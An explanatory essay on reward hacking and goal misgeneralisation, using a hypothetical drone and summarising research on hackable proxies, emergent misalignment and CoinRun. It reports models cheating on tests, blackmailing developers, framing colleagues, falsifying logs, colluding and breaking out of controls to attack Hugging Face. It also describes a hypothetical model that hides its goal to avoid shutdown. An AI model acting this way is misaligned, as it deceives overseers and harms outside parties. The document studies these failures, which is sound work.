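Designers have to write every reward, including one meant to produce neutrality, as a program that computes a score from things it can measure. A drone's scoring program can count the missile sites that the simulator marks as destroyed, but it can't measure whether the strikes helped win a campaign or whether the operator would have approved of them on reflection. Designers therefore score what the program can count and subtract points for the harms they have thought of, such as hitting a school. Anything they haven't thought of, such as destroying the radio tower in Hamilton's story, doesn't change the score.

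An agent may interfere with things its reward omits. If flying low over a village saves the drone one step, and the reward doesn't count noise or falling debris, the highest-reward policy flies over the village every time. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), who showed that optimising a reward that covers only some of what people care about can make the outcome arbitrarily bad. Their result assumes, roughly, that each extra unit of a good thing is worth less than the last and requires giving up more of everything else.

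In a well-known early case from 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described an agent that was supposed to race a boat in a video game but instead went round in circles collecting power-ups. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent exploits a gap between the reward its designers wrote and the one they meant. This gap is easy to close once someone has seen the boat circling, but it is much harder to know in advance that a reward has no such gaps.

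### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Call the reward that designers write the proxy, and the reward that would score everything as they really value it the true reward. Skalse and colleagues asked when an agent could improve its proxy score by doing something worse. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy $\pi$. A proxy and a true reward are hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

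$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable. Ties don't count as hacking, so an unhackable proxy may score two policies equally even when the true reward ranks one above the other.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy pays only for the attic and the bedroom. Here are three things the robot might do:

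| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cleans the attic | 1 | 1 |
| Cleans the bedroom and the kitchen | 1 | 2 |
| Cleans nothing | 0 | 0 |

No switch among these three policies, or among all eight combinations of rooms, raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. But suppose the robot can also act at random, cleaning the bedroom and kitchen with 90% probability each day and otherwise cleaning nothing. This policy averages 0.9 on the proxy and 1.8 on the true reward. Switching to the attic every day raises the proxy to 1 and lowers the true reward to 1. The same rewards are now hackable because the robot has more policies to choose from.

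Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. In any environment with finitely many states and actions, a proxy reward is unhackable over the set of all stationary policies (those whose action probabilities depend only on the current state) only if it ranks them in the same order as the true reward does. The only exceptions are cases where one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

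The reason is easiest to see if the agent can also toss a coin at the start of a run to choose which of two policies to follow throughout. Two unhackable rewards of this kind share a best policy and a worst one. Suppose some policy scores 40% of the way from worst to best under the proxy, but 60% under the true reward. Tossing a coin between the best and worst policies scores 50% under both rewards. Switching to the coin toss therefore raises the proxy score from 40% to 50% and lowers the true score from 60% to 50%. To rule out every switch like this, each policy must have exactly the same score under both rewards.

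Stationary policies need a different argument, because an agent that follows one can't remember the result of a coin toss. Skalse and colleagues use the fact that a policy's value depends linearly on its visit counts, which measure how often it takes each action in each state. Each reward corresponds to a direction in the space of visit counts. Unless the two rewards' directions coincide, some small change in the visit counts raises the value under one reward and lowers it under the other. The argument applies wherever the visit counts can change slightly in every direction, so it still holds if we consider only policies whose proxy score is close to the best possible, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

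A finite list of policies, such as every deterministic policy in a finite environment, allows more unhackable proxies. Skalse and colleagues show that for any true reward, some other reward distinguishes between policies on the list, ranks them differently from the true reward, and is still unhackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. Any list of two policies breaks this condition. If the true reward prefers one of the two, a proxy that distinguishes them must either agree with the true reward or reverse its ranking.

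Designers who know that a safe proxy exists still don't know which one it is, and they can't check a candidate without knowing the true reward. Skalse and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb for the cleaning robot: omitting rooms is harmless if the omitted rooms together matter less than any single room the proxy includes. The drone's reward would meet that standard only if everything it omits, taken together, mattered less than a single missile site, so a reward that omits the operator's life fails.

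### What the theorem means for trained agents

Skalse and colleagues stress that an agent won't necessarily hack a hackable reward, and they call their own definition "arguably too strict". Under it, a reward is hackable if it and the intended reward rank any two policies in opposite orders, even if training would never come across those policies. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward is hackable because it gives no credit for solving climate change, though no one needs to worry that the robot will wash more plates instead of solving climate change.

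The theorem also doesn't quite cover deep reinforcement learning, because it assumes that policies can be varied slightly in every direction. A neural network with fewer parameters than its environment has states can represent infinitely many policies, but these are a small part of all possible policies, and some slight changes to them give policies the network can't represent. Skalse and colleagues describe two infinite sets of policies with this kind of restriction. One allows a safe proxy that differs from the true reward, while in the other a similar attempt to simplify the reward fails. They leave the general question open.

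Designers who want neutral conduct may not need an unhackable reward. They need training to produce a policy that leaves the operator alone, even if the reward ranks two mediocre policies incorrectly. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Leike and others that, for any behaviour designers want, some reward function makes it optimal. A reward that makes neutral conduct optimal for the drone therefore exists in principle, which is a good reason not to take the theorem as proof that reward can never produce neutrality.

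It doesn't help much with a guarantee, though, because designers would have to find this reward and training would have to reach its best policy. Experiments suggest that ordinary attempts often fail. In a 2022 study described by Skalse and colleagues, Pan and colleagues wrote imperfect proxies for several environments and found reward hacking in five of nine settings. Sometimes the true reward rose with the proxy for a while, then suddenly collapsed as the proxy kept rising, so designers who stopped checking the true reward while it was still rising would have missed the change.

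When a drone is trained in simulation, its return depends on the simulator as well as the reward, so an inaccurate simulator can reverse the ranking of two routes even if the reward is right. Suppose a low route is worth 100 points if the drone survives and a high route is worth 80. In the simulator, the drone has a 95% chance of surviving the low route and a 90% chance of surviving the high one, so the low route looks better, at 95 points to 72. If the real chance is 60% on the low route and still 90% on the high one, the low route is worth only 60 points and the high route is better.

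*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls this model exploitation and proves that it is essentially unavoidable over large sets of policies. Even when the set is finite, there may be no safe simulator that ranks policies differently from reality. The paper also finds a safe planning horizon, within which an agent avoids all but small errors of this kind, so a poor simulator is less of a risk for a drone that plans only a few steps ahead.

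### Learning the reward from people's judgements

People can often recognise good behaviour even when they can't write a formula for it. Designers can show people recordings of two sorties, ask which is better, and train a second neural network, called a reward model, to predict their answers. The agent then trains on the reward model's scores. This improves on a list of penalties because people can object to behaviour that no one thought to list. If they see the drone duck behind a ridge whenever a veto is due, they can mark it down even if no one has written a rule against it.

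But the reward model is still a proxy, and it can reflect only what the judges see. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed itself between the object and the camera in a way that tricked the reward model. A drone whose judges watch footage from its own camera could similarly earn high ratings by pointing the camera away from the damage.

The reward model will also make mistakes, and the agent tends to find them during training. Suppose the model scores 990 of 1,000 possible manoeuvres correctly and badly overrates the other ten. It is 99% accurate, but an agent that searches for the highest score may well settle on one of those ten. Designers can correct the mistakes that judges notice by asking for new judgements as the agent's behaviour changes, but judges won't notice damage that stays out of the camera's view.

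Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They recommend using them only to train a policy in a safe, controlled setting, and validating the policy before deploying it. They also acknowledge that, as of 2022, developers who took some care had usually avoided reward hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a repaired reward is unhackable, but only relative to two policies, a reference policy and the best policy under the repaired reward. The proof could help someone decide whether to replace an old controller with a new one, but it doesn't cover the policies that training passes through.

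### How cheating changes a measurement

Developers also train language models on tasks that a program can score, for instance by running tests on the code a model writes. This avoids the problem of human judges missing mistakes, but the model can learn to exploit flaws in the scoring program instead. The tests that evaluators use after training have the same problem.

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, encountered cheating in June when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. METR counted it as cheating when the model improved its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task ruled out. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected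 more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up, and its time-horizon estimate depended greatly on how it scored those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
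| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tests |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR doesn't consider any of the three robust. It also thinks that the prompts and exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so designers may be able to fix some of the problem by improving their instructions. But a buyer who saw only the raw score would have badly misjudged what the model could do without cheating. A military that scores its drones automatically could similarly misjudge their obedience if a drone found a way to make the scoring program record an ignored veto as obeyed.

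### From cheating on tests to acting against people

An agent can cheat on its programming tests without harming its operators, but in 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to reward hack during reinforcement learning also became misaligned in unrelated situations. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when a narrow fault spreads into broad bad behaviour. Two groups have since tried to reproduce the result with models that anyone can download.

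In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Meta's language model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests. The prompt included hints about ways to pass without solving the problem, such as ending the program before any test ran. They repeated the training five times, and by the end the models that had learned to hack the tests did so in nearly every attempt.

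They then tested the models in situations unrelated to programming. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop its developers from installing a system to detect misalignment. In another, it worked as a trading assistant and could gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking financial rules. A third test used an automated auditor to probe for deception, cooperation with misuse and other faults. Misalignment rose as the models learned to hack, but it did not rise in runs that never learned to hack.

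Two remedies worked. The first repaired the tests so that hacking no longer earned reward. The second, inoculation prompting, left the tests broken but told the model during training that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. The model still hacked, but its misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that had never learned to hack. Jose and Stastny describe inoculation prompting as the most reliable remedy in Anthropic's experiments. A plausible explanation is that a model with permission to cheat is less likely to learn to see itself as an agent that defies its developers.

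Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model this attitude in advance by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model came to describe hacking favourably, even when challenged. But after reinforcement learning, it was more misaligned than the models that hadn't seen the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. The researchers suspect that the documents strengthened an existing association between hacking and misbehaviour. An agent's stated view of its training is therefore poor evidence of how that training will affect it.

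Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, got much less consistent results at the UK AI Security Institute. They trained four models from two families, and all four learned to hack when the prompt described the hacks. Misalignment often rose on the blackmail and framing tests, but GPT-OSS-120B, the largest model, barely changed. Two copies of one small model, which had learned about the hacks from documents, framed the colleague in 65% and 39% of tests despite identical training.

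Golechha and colleagues also found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. In a discussion of the work, they agreed that low misalignment rates and wide error bars made this result hard to interpret. The result is therefore weak evidence against the clearer benefit that Jose and Stastny found, but that benefit comes from one model and one set of programming problems.

A remedy can also hide misalignment instead of removing it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with poisonous ingredients. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when a prompt described a user bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. In another experiment, models given further training on up to 10,000 harmless conversations looked fine on standard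 tests but misbehaved when the prompt resembled the original bad data. After training with inoculation prompts, later prompts of a similar form could also trigger misalignment, even if they had the opposite meaning.

These models learned by imitating examples, not from reward, and the problem was smaller when the examples came from the model itself, as they do in reinforcement learning. But *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that behaviour can also depend heavily on the prompt after reinforcement learning. Two small Qwen models hacked almost every time during training with an inoculation prompt, and almost stopped when researchers removed the prompt. The method is meant to produce this result, but the hacking could come back if an operator happened to give an order that resembled the training prompt.

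Whether a drone's reward hacking spreads to other misbehaviour depends on what its controller learned before reward training. Jose and Stastny think that human text teaches language models to associate reward hacking with broader misbehaviour. *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) supports this with fine-tuning experiments in which GPT-4.1, trained on examples of harmless hacks, went on to evade shutdown and write fantasies about dictatorship. A drone controller trained only on sensor readings lacks these associations, so if it learns to cut the radio link to earn reward, the habit probably won't spread to unrelated misconduct.

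### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran several models with reduced safeguards through ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which each agent has to exploit a specified software weakness and retrieve a short string, called a flag, as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol.

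OpenAI invited outside researchers to study the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, communicated through an unsanctioned message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

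The trouble usually started with agents that the test's developers had unintentionally given impossible tasks, in which the specified weakness couldn't be exploited. These agents could pass only by cheating, much like the models that Jose and Stastny trained on wrong tests. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues similarly found that agents take more forbidden shortcuts when the approved route is blocked.

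Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the flags, but they expected the scorer to also read the record of their actions and disqualify any agent that hadn't used the intended weakness. Hundreds of agents were trying to get past this check, which OpenAI had not implemented. Some also learned to falsify these records, and METR found falsified passages, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

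The agents deceived their creators, evaded their controls and attacked an outside company, so their conduct wasn't neutral. They also identified the attack as outside their assigned task, so it's hard to attribute it to a simple misunderstanding. But they were trying to pass the test and OpenAI's controls were in the way, which is enough to explain their conduct without a grudge against OpenAI.

It is less clear how much of this came from training by reward. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI traced the behaviour to its research environment more than two months before the breach and considered it a failure of alignment as much as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company missed several warnings, or failed to act on them. The plan of action in OpenAI's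 *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers reinforcement learning, among other areas. But METR's investigation didn't cover the earlier incidents in training, so its report can't confirm the connection. METR also had to rely on AI agents, which it says are often unreliable, to read most of the transcripts.

### Whether better graders reduce hacking or move it

Designers can repair a reward when they find a hack, but optimists and pessimists disagree about whether better specifications and graders reduce reward hacking or just move it to whatever they still miss. Optimists can cite the success of this approach for Jose and Stastny, whose models stayed well behaved when the tests had no exploitable flaws. Pessimists can answer that those tests covered only 103 small programming problems, and that the agents in the Hugging Face incident responded to the prospect of a stricter check by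 trying to fool it.

Researchers could test this by training copies of the same agent against successive versions of a grader, each repaired to catch the hacks found under the previous one. People who hadn't built the grader would then examine the agents' full records for hacks it had missed. Suppose hacking shows up in 200 of 1,000 runs under the first version, and the repaired version flags only 20. If the outside examiners also find about 20, the repairs have worked, but if they still find 200, most of the hacking now takes forms the grader doesn't detect. The experiment should include tasks that can't be passed honestly, since those seem to provoke the most hacking. It should also use increasingly capable agents, because a grader that works on one model may fail on a more capable one.

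The examiners would need more than the agents' own explanations. Golechha and colleagues found that some models worked on an honest solution in their written reasoning and then hacked anyway. This happened more often when training strongly penalised them for drifting from their original behaviour.

METR raises the same difficulty about GPT-5.6 Sol. It found the model's fairly obvious cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR might worry more if future models show far fewer faults, since those models may have learned to avoid detection. It says an ordinary pre-release evaluation can't rule this out, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

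## Whether the right reward produces the right goal

Even if a drone's designers write exactly the reward they mean and every sortie is scored correctly, the drone may finish training with a goal they did not intend, because more than one goal can fit the same training record. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the drone later meets a situation where its goal and the intended one require different actions, and it competently pursues the wrong goal.

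Goal misgeneralisation differs from reward hacking, though an operator could easily confuse the two. An agent that hacks its reward scores well on the reward as written, whereas Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a misgeneralising agent scores badly even on the reward that trained it. A program that still scored the drone in the field could therefore detect misgeneralisation, though perhaps only after the damage was done.

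Goal misgeneralisation also differs from a loss of competence, and Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) show both failures in the same agent in *Goal Misgeneralization*. The agent was rewarded for visiting coloured spheres in the right order and penalised for visiting them in the wrong order. In training, a bot that knew the order often accompanied the agent, which learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a loss of competence. When they swapped in a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent got past the obstacles as skilfully as before but kept following the bot, although its observations included its own falling rewards, and it collected so many penalties that it did far worse than an agent acting at random.

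Langosco and colleagues turn this distinction into a formal test by comparing two explanations of the path $\tau$ that an agent takes in a new environment. The quantity $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ is the probability of that path averaged over agents that each pursue some reward function, and $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ is its probability averaged over fixed rules that turn observations into actions without any goal. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward is low and, on average,

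$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

On a small grid, the test put the probability of goal-directed behaviour at 99.99% for a policy that reliably walked to where the goal used to be. The probability was about 7% for a policy that had memorised its moves and wandered when it started elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes intractable as environments get larger, so people mostly judge whether an agent is goal-directed by watching it.

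### The coin, the keys and the chests

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the far right. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin somewhere else. The agents still dodged the enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Going right had earned the same reward in training as getting the coin, and the agents had learned something closer to going right. This is a proxy goal, meaning a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere.

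Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and got the same result. They also made the coin invisible, which hardly changed the agent's score. The agent apparently collected coins only when it happened to run into them.

Even "go right" is too simple a description of what the network had learned. The training algorithm uses an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future return. The algorithm uses these estimates to determine which actions to strengthen. In Langosco and colleagues' agent, the critic gave its highest estimates at the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it kept moving right in all 114 tests. If the actor had shared the critic's goal, the agent would have stayed at the wall or returned to it. Rewarding the agent for reaching the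 coin had therefore produced two different proxy goals, one in the actor and one in the critic.

In a second game, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was a good policy. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the run trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it was already carrying.

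Keys had never earned the agent a point, so it had come to pursue a means as though it were an end. Langosco and colleagues suggest that this happened partly because the agent encountered keys more often than rewards, which made keys easier to learn from. Staying in the air is useful to a drone at almost every step of almost every sortie, so a drone could plausibly learn to value that for its own sake too. Such a drone would have a reason to resist an order to land, even if the designers' reward gave it none.

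Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agents go for it far more reliably in the tests, and more random levels helped further. Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. A maze experiment, in which the goal was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, was less encouraging because the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese's training positions covered quite a large area. In both games, the designers also knew which feature to vary because they had built the misleading pattern into the training levels themselves.

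### The same mistake in arithmetic

Shah and colleagues also found the problem in Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it ten example conversations about evaluating expressions such as $x + y - 3$, in which the model asked the user for the values of the two unknowns and then gave the answer. Gopher behaved correctly when an expression had one or three unknowns, but when there were none, it still asked a question before answering. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" The instructions had told it to give the value once it knew all the variables, but every example contained at least one question, and the model had apparently learned that asking one was part of the task.

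Gopher learned this task without reward, so the problem isn't limited to reinforcement learning. Anything that stays the same throughout training can become part of the goal. A drone's training might have many such constants, including a radio that always works, an operator who always answers and a sortie that always ends on time.

### Why the record cannot choose between goals

If goals A and B call for the same actions throughout training, the training record $D$ is equally probable under both, and Bayes' rule gives

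$$\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(B\mid D)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(D\mid A)}{P(D\mid B)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

An observer who thought before training that the agent was twice as likely to learn to pursue the coin as the exit should still think so afterwards. A million more levels of the same kind wouldn't change that ratio, but watching the agent play a single level with the coin in the middle might nearly settle which goal it learned.

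This creates a problem for honesty, which neutral conduct requires. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, consider developers who train an agent to answer questions, including some about facts the developers cannot observe. In one example, a drone streams its camera and laser measurements to a person who can't interpret the laser data, so the drone may know much better than the person how far away an object is. The developers want the drone to report what it believes, but it could instead learn to give whatever answer an evaluator would accept. As long as the evaluations in training are correct, both ways of answering receive the highest reward.

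Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based on feedback about behaviour alone is certain to produce the honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem doesn't give a probability of failure, so honest agents could still be the usual result. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine the network's internals. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an agent acts on an internal model of the world, and they derive bounds on what its past behaviour can reveal about its behaviour in a new environment. An observer can therefore predict something from past behaviour, but no analysis of that behaviour can overcome those bounds.

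### What settles it instead

Since the goals earn the same reward, something else must determine which one a network learns. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to favour proxy goals that are simpler to detect than the intended goal or that occur more often. This prediction is reasonable but vague, and attempts to make it more precise have produced some odd results.

In another of their mazes, the agent learned to reach a yellow line. When it had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time, so it seemed to follow colour more than shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version to find out why. The network receives an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is red and green together, so an agent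 can detect a yellow line using the red grid, the green grid or both. On a black background, agents trained on the yellow line split about evenly when they had to choose between a red line and a green one. These agents differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the network's starting parameters and which levels it trains on.

The apparent preference for yellow was therefore largely, but not entirely, an arbitrary choice of channel, since an agent's choice between the red and green lines explained only about half of the variation in how it chose between the gem and the red line.

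Of 512 agents that learned to find a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. If one training run in 500 goes wrong in a particular way, designers who retrain their agent 100 times still have an 82% chance of never seeing it. A military would probably train one network and copy it to every drone, so it would run this risk only once, but if that run went wrong, every drone would have the same flaw.

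Differences between seeds can also be useful. Shah and colleagues suggest training systems to represent several rules that fit the data and to consult a person when those rules disagree. A drone with one network that looks for red and another that looks for green would detect that a red line is ambiguous. However, the networks may all make the same mistake, as nearly all the CoinRun agents did, and a drone that has lost contact cannot consult anyone.

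The order of training also matters. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 agents to find objects of a given shape and colour in mazes, some in one stage and some in two stages with different goals. They then offered each agent pairs of objects, including many it had never seen. The agents' choices were orderly, although nothing in the training required them to have consistent preferences about unfamiliar objects. The researchers gave each object a score for each agent. For about 90% of held-out pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

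Their agents generally followed shape more than colour, the opposite of what the yellow gem result suggested. Both studies used the same training algorithm and broadly similar networks, so seemingly minor details of the images and objects can reverse which feature the agents follow.

Brown and Young explain the preferences with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the value of the goal object to a fixed level $V$ and divides the increase among its features:

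$$\Delta v = \frac{V - v(g)}{g^{\top} M g}\; M g$$

Here $g$ lists the goal's features, $v(g)$ is its value before training, and $M$ describes how easily the network learns each feature and which features it confuses. Suppose $V = 1$, the network confuses no features, and $M$ gives shape four times the weight of colour. The agent trains first on a red cross and then on a red ring.

| | Red | Cross | Ring | Red cross | Red ring | Blue cross |
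|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| After the second stage | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The second stage succeeds in raising the red ring's value to 1. But no crosses appeared in it, so nothing reduced their value, and the agent now prefers its old goal to its new one. The ring shape also ends up with a value of only 0.64, rather than the 0.80 it would have had if the agent had trained only on red rings, because redness already supplied some of the value. Brown and Young observed both effects in their real agents. A drone trained first to destroy missile sites and then to obey its operator may likewise keep its first goal at full strength if the two goals never conflict in the second stage.

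The model has 57 adjustable numbers for all 298 agents, while each network has about 4.8 million parameters. When the researchers fitted the model to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two. This is the most hopeful result here, because it suggests that people could forecast an agent's goals from its training history. However, the researchers tested only mazes, with one type of network, one algorithm and a single seed for each agent. A version of the model that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order probably accounts for a fairly small part of the differences between agents.

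### When a shortcut costs the agent its skill

Some agents that learn a bad shortcut just perform worse when it fails, rather than competently pursuing the wrong goal. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested agents that had mastered Atari games on easier versions of those games. In Pong, the computer's paddle follows the ball up and down, and agents learn to judge the ball's height from the paddle. When the researchers froze that paddle while the ball travelled towards the agent, the agent played worse, though a person would find the game no harder.

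The study tested agents and 128 people on 15 games and one altered version of each. People scored higher on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games. IMPALA, which held up best of the standard deep learning agents, lost more than half its performance in 10. Agents that received a list of objects instead of raw pixels coped better with colour changes, but most still did badly when the rules of play changed.

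Most of this is loss of competence, so it isn't evidence that the agents acquired dangerous goals. Kangaroo may be an exception, because agents in that game concentrated on fighting enemies instead of rescuing a child. Each agent also learned a single game from scratch, and a controller built on a language model might do better. But a similar shortcut could affect a drone's obedience. If vetoes in training always arrived with a burst of radio traffic, the drone might respond to the burst and miss a veto that came without one. It would then disobey an order it had never learned to recognise, even though its goal was fine.

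### Training on the levels an agent fails

Adding random coins works if the designers know that the coin's position matters. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) try to remove this requirement by changing the training objective.

Suppose the coin and the exit are in different places in 1% of training levels, and the best possible score in every level is 1. An agent that always heads for the exit scores 1 in 99% of levels and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.99. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average could easily stop there. Regret measures the failure differently. An agent's regret in a level $\theta$ is the gap between the best possible return and its own:

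$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

This agent's regret is 1 in the 1% of levels where the coin and the exit are in different places. By comparison, an agent that heads for the coin but fails one time in 100 has an expected regret of 0.01 in every level.

| | Average when 1% of levels separate coin and exit | Average when all levels do | Highest regret in any level |
|---|---|---|---|
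| Always heads for the exit | 0.99 | 0 | 1 |
| Heads for the coin, fails 1% of the time | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Ordinary training does not favor the second agent. Minimax regret training does, because it searches for the policy whose worst regret is smallest. In practice, a second program, the adversary, keeps choosing levels where the agent's regret is high. If the agent ignores the coin, the adversary gives it more and more levels with the coin away from the exit, until ignoring the coin no longer earns a high reward.

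Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove two theorems. The first covers ordinary training, which may miss the best average return by a margin $\varepsilon$. If the share of separating levels is no larger than $\varepsilon$, some policy passes training but pursues the proxy goal perfectly after deployment. This shows only that misgeneralisation is possible. The second theorem guarantees that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest worst-case regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return after deployment, whatever mixture of levels it meets. This is because an agent that can see which level it is in could in principle do the best thing in each, so the smallest worst-case regret is zero. A policy within 0.01 of zero therefore can't lose more than 0.01 on average in any mixture.

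The theorem assumes that the range of levels available in training includes those the agent will meet in use. The adversary can make a rare level common, but it can't use one outside that range. The reward must also be right in the unusual levels, where designers are most likely to get it wrong. If the agent can't see everything relevant about its level, as when a drone can't distinguish a decoy from a missile site, even the best policy may have some regret, which weakens the guarantee.

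Experiments in three small grid games varied the share of separating levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. To produce the right goal, ordinary training needed a share of about 10% in two of the games and about 1% in the third, so the 2% that largely fixed CoinRun isn't a general rule. In a game with cheese in a corner, every regret-based method succeeded at 1%. But each method failed below some share, whereas the theorem has no such threshold. With no separating levels at all, the adversaries had none to replay, and only a version that could edit levels to create them avoided the problem.

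The other difficulty was estimating regret, which requires knowing the best possible return. The practical method used the highest return the agent had ever achieved in a level. If an agent has never opened more than one chest in a maze where it could open three, its best score matches its usual score. Its estimated regret is then zero, and the adversary moves on from a level where the agent is doing badly. For this reason, one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests game. The researchers could calculate the exact best return because the mazes were simple, but nobody can do this for a real combat sortie. When they gave the method the exact return, it performed well in all three games, even with only one separating level in 100,000.

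Minimax regret would also make matters worse for Hamilton's drone. Under the original reward, an obedient drone has a regret of 40 because it gives up 40 points by not cutting the radio link. The adversary would choose the sorties where disobedience gains the most points and train the drone on those. The method makes an agent more reliably pursue the reward as written, which helps only if the reward is right.

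### Loyalty and lack of opportunity

Suppose a drone has flown 10,000 simulated sorties without acting against its operator. It may have learned to leave the operator alone, or it may equally have learned to destroy missile sites by any means that works and never flown a sortie in which opposing the operator would have helped. Both goals would produce the same record if vetoes never reduced the drone's reward, or if the simulator contained no radio tower.

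If the designers gave the loyal goal an 80% chance beforehand, the 10,000 sorties leave it at 80%. Suppose they add 20 sorties in which the operator vetoes a valuable target and the tower is within reach, and that a drone with the other goal would attack the tower in half of such sorties. The chance that it would never attack is about one in a million, so 20 sorties without an attack should nearly rule out that goal. These 20 provide far more evidence about the drone's goal than the 10,000. In the CoinRun experiments, a fairly small share of informative levels both revealed and changed what the agents learned.

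But the 20 sorties can't rule out a goal that leads to misbehavior only in some other way. Shah and colleagues describe an extreme case, a model that pursues an undesired goal but knows that people may shut it down if it acts badly, so it behaves exactly like the intended model throughout training. A drone like this is certain to pass up all 20 opportunities, so the test provides no evidence against it. Their case is hypothetical, and a small controller with no information about the world outside its simulator could hardly reason this way. It could still learn a cruder version, such as leaving the tower alone whenever some feature common to the test sorties is present.

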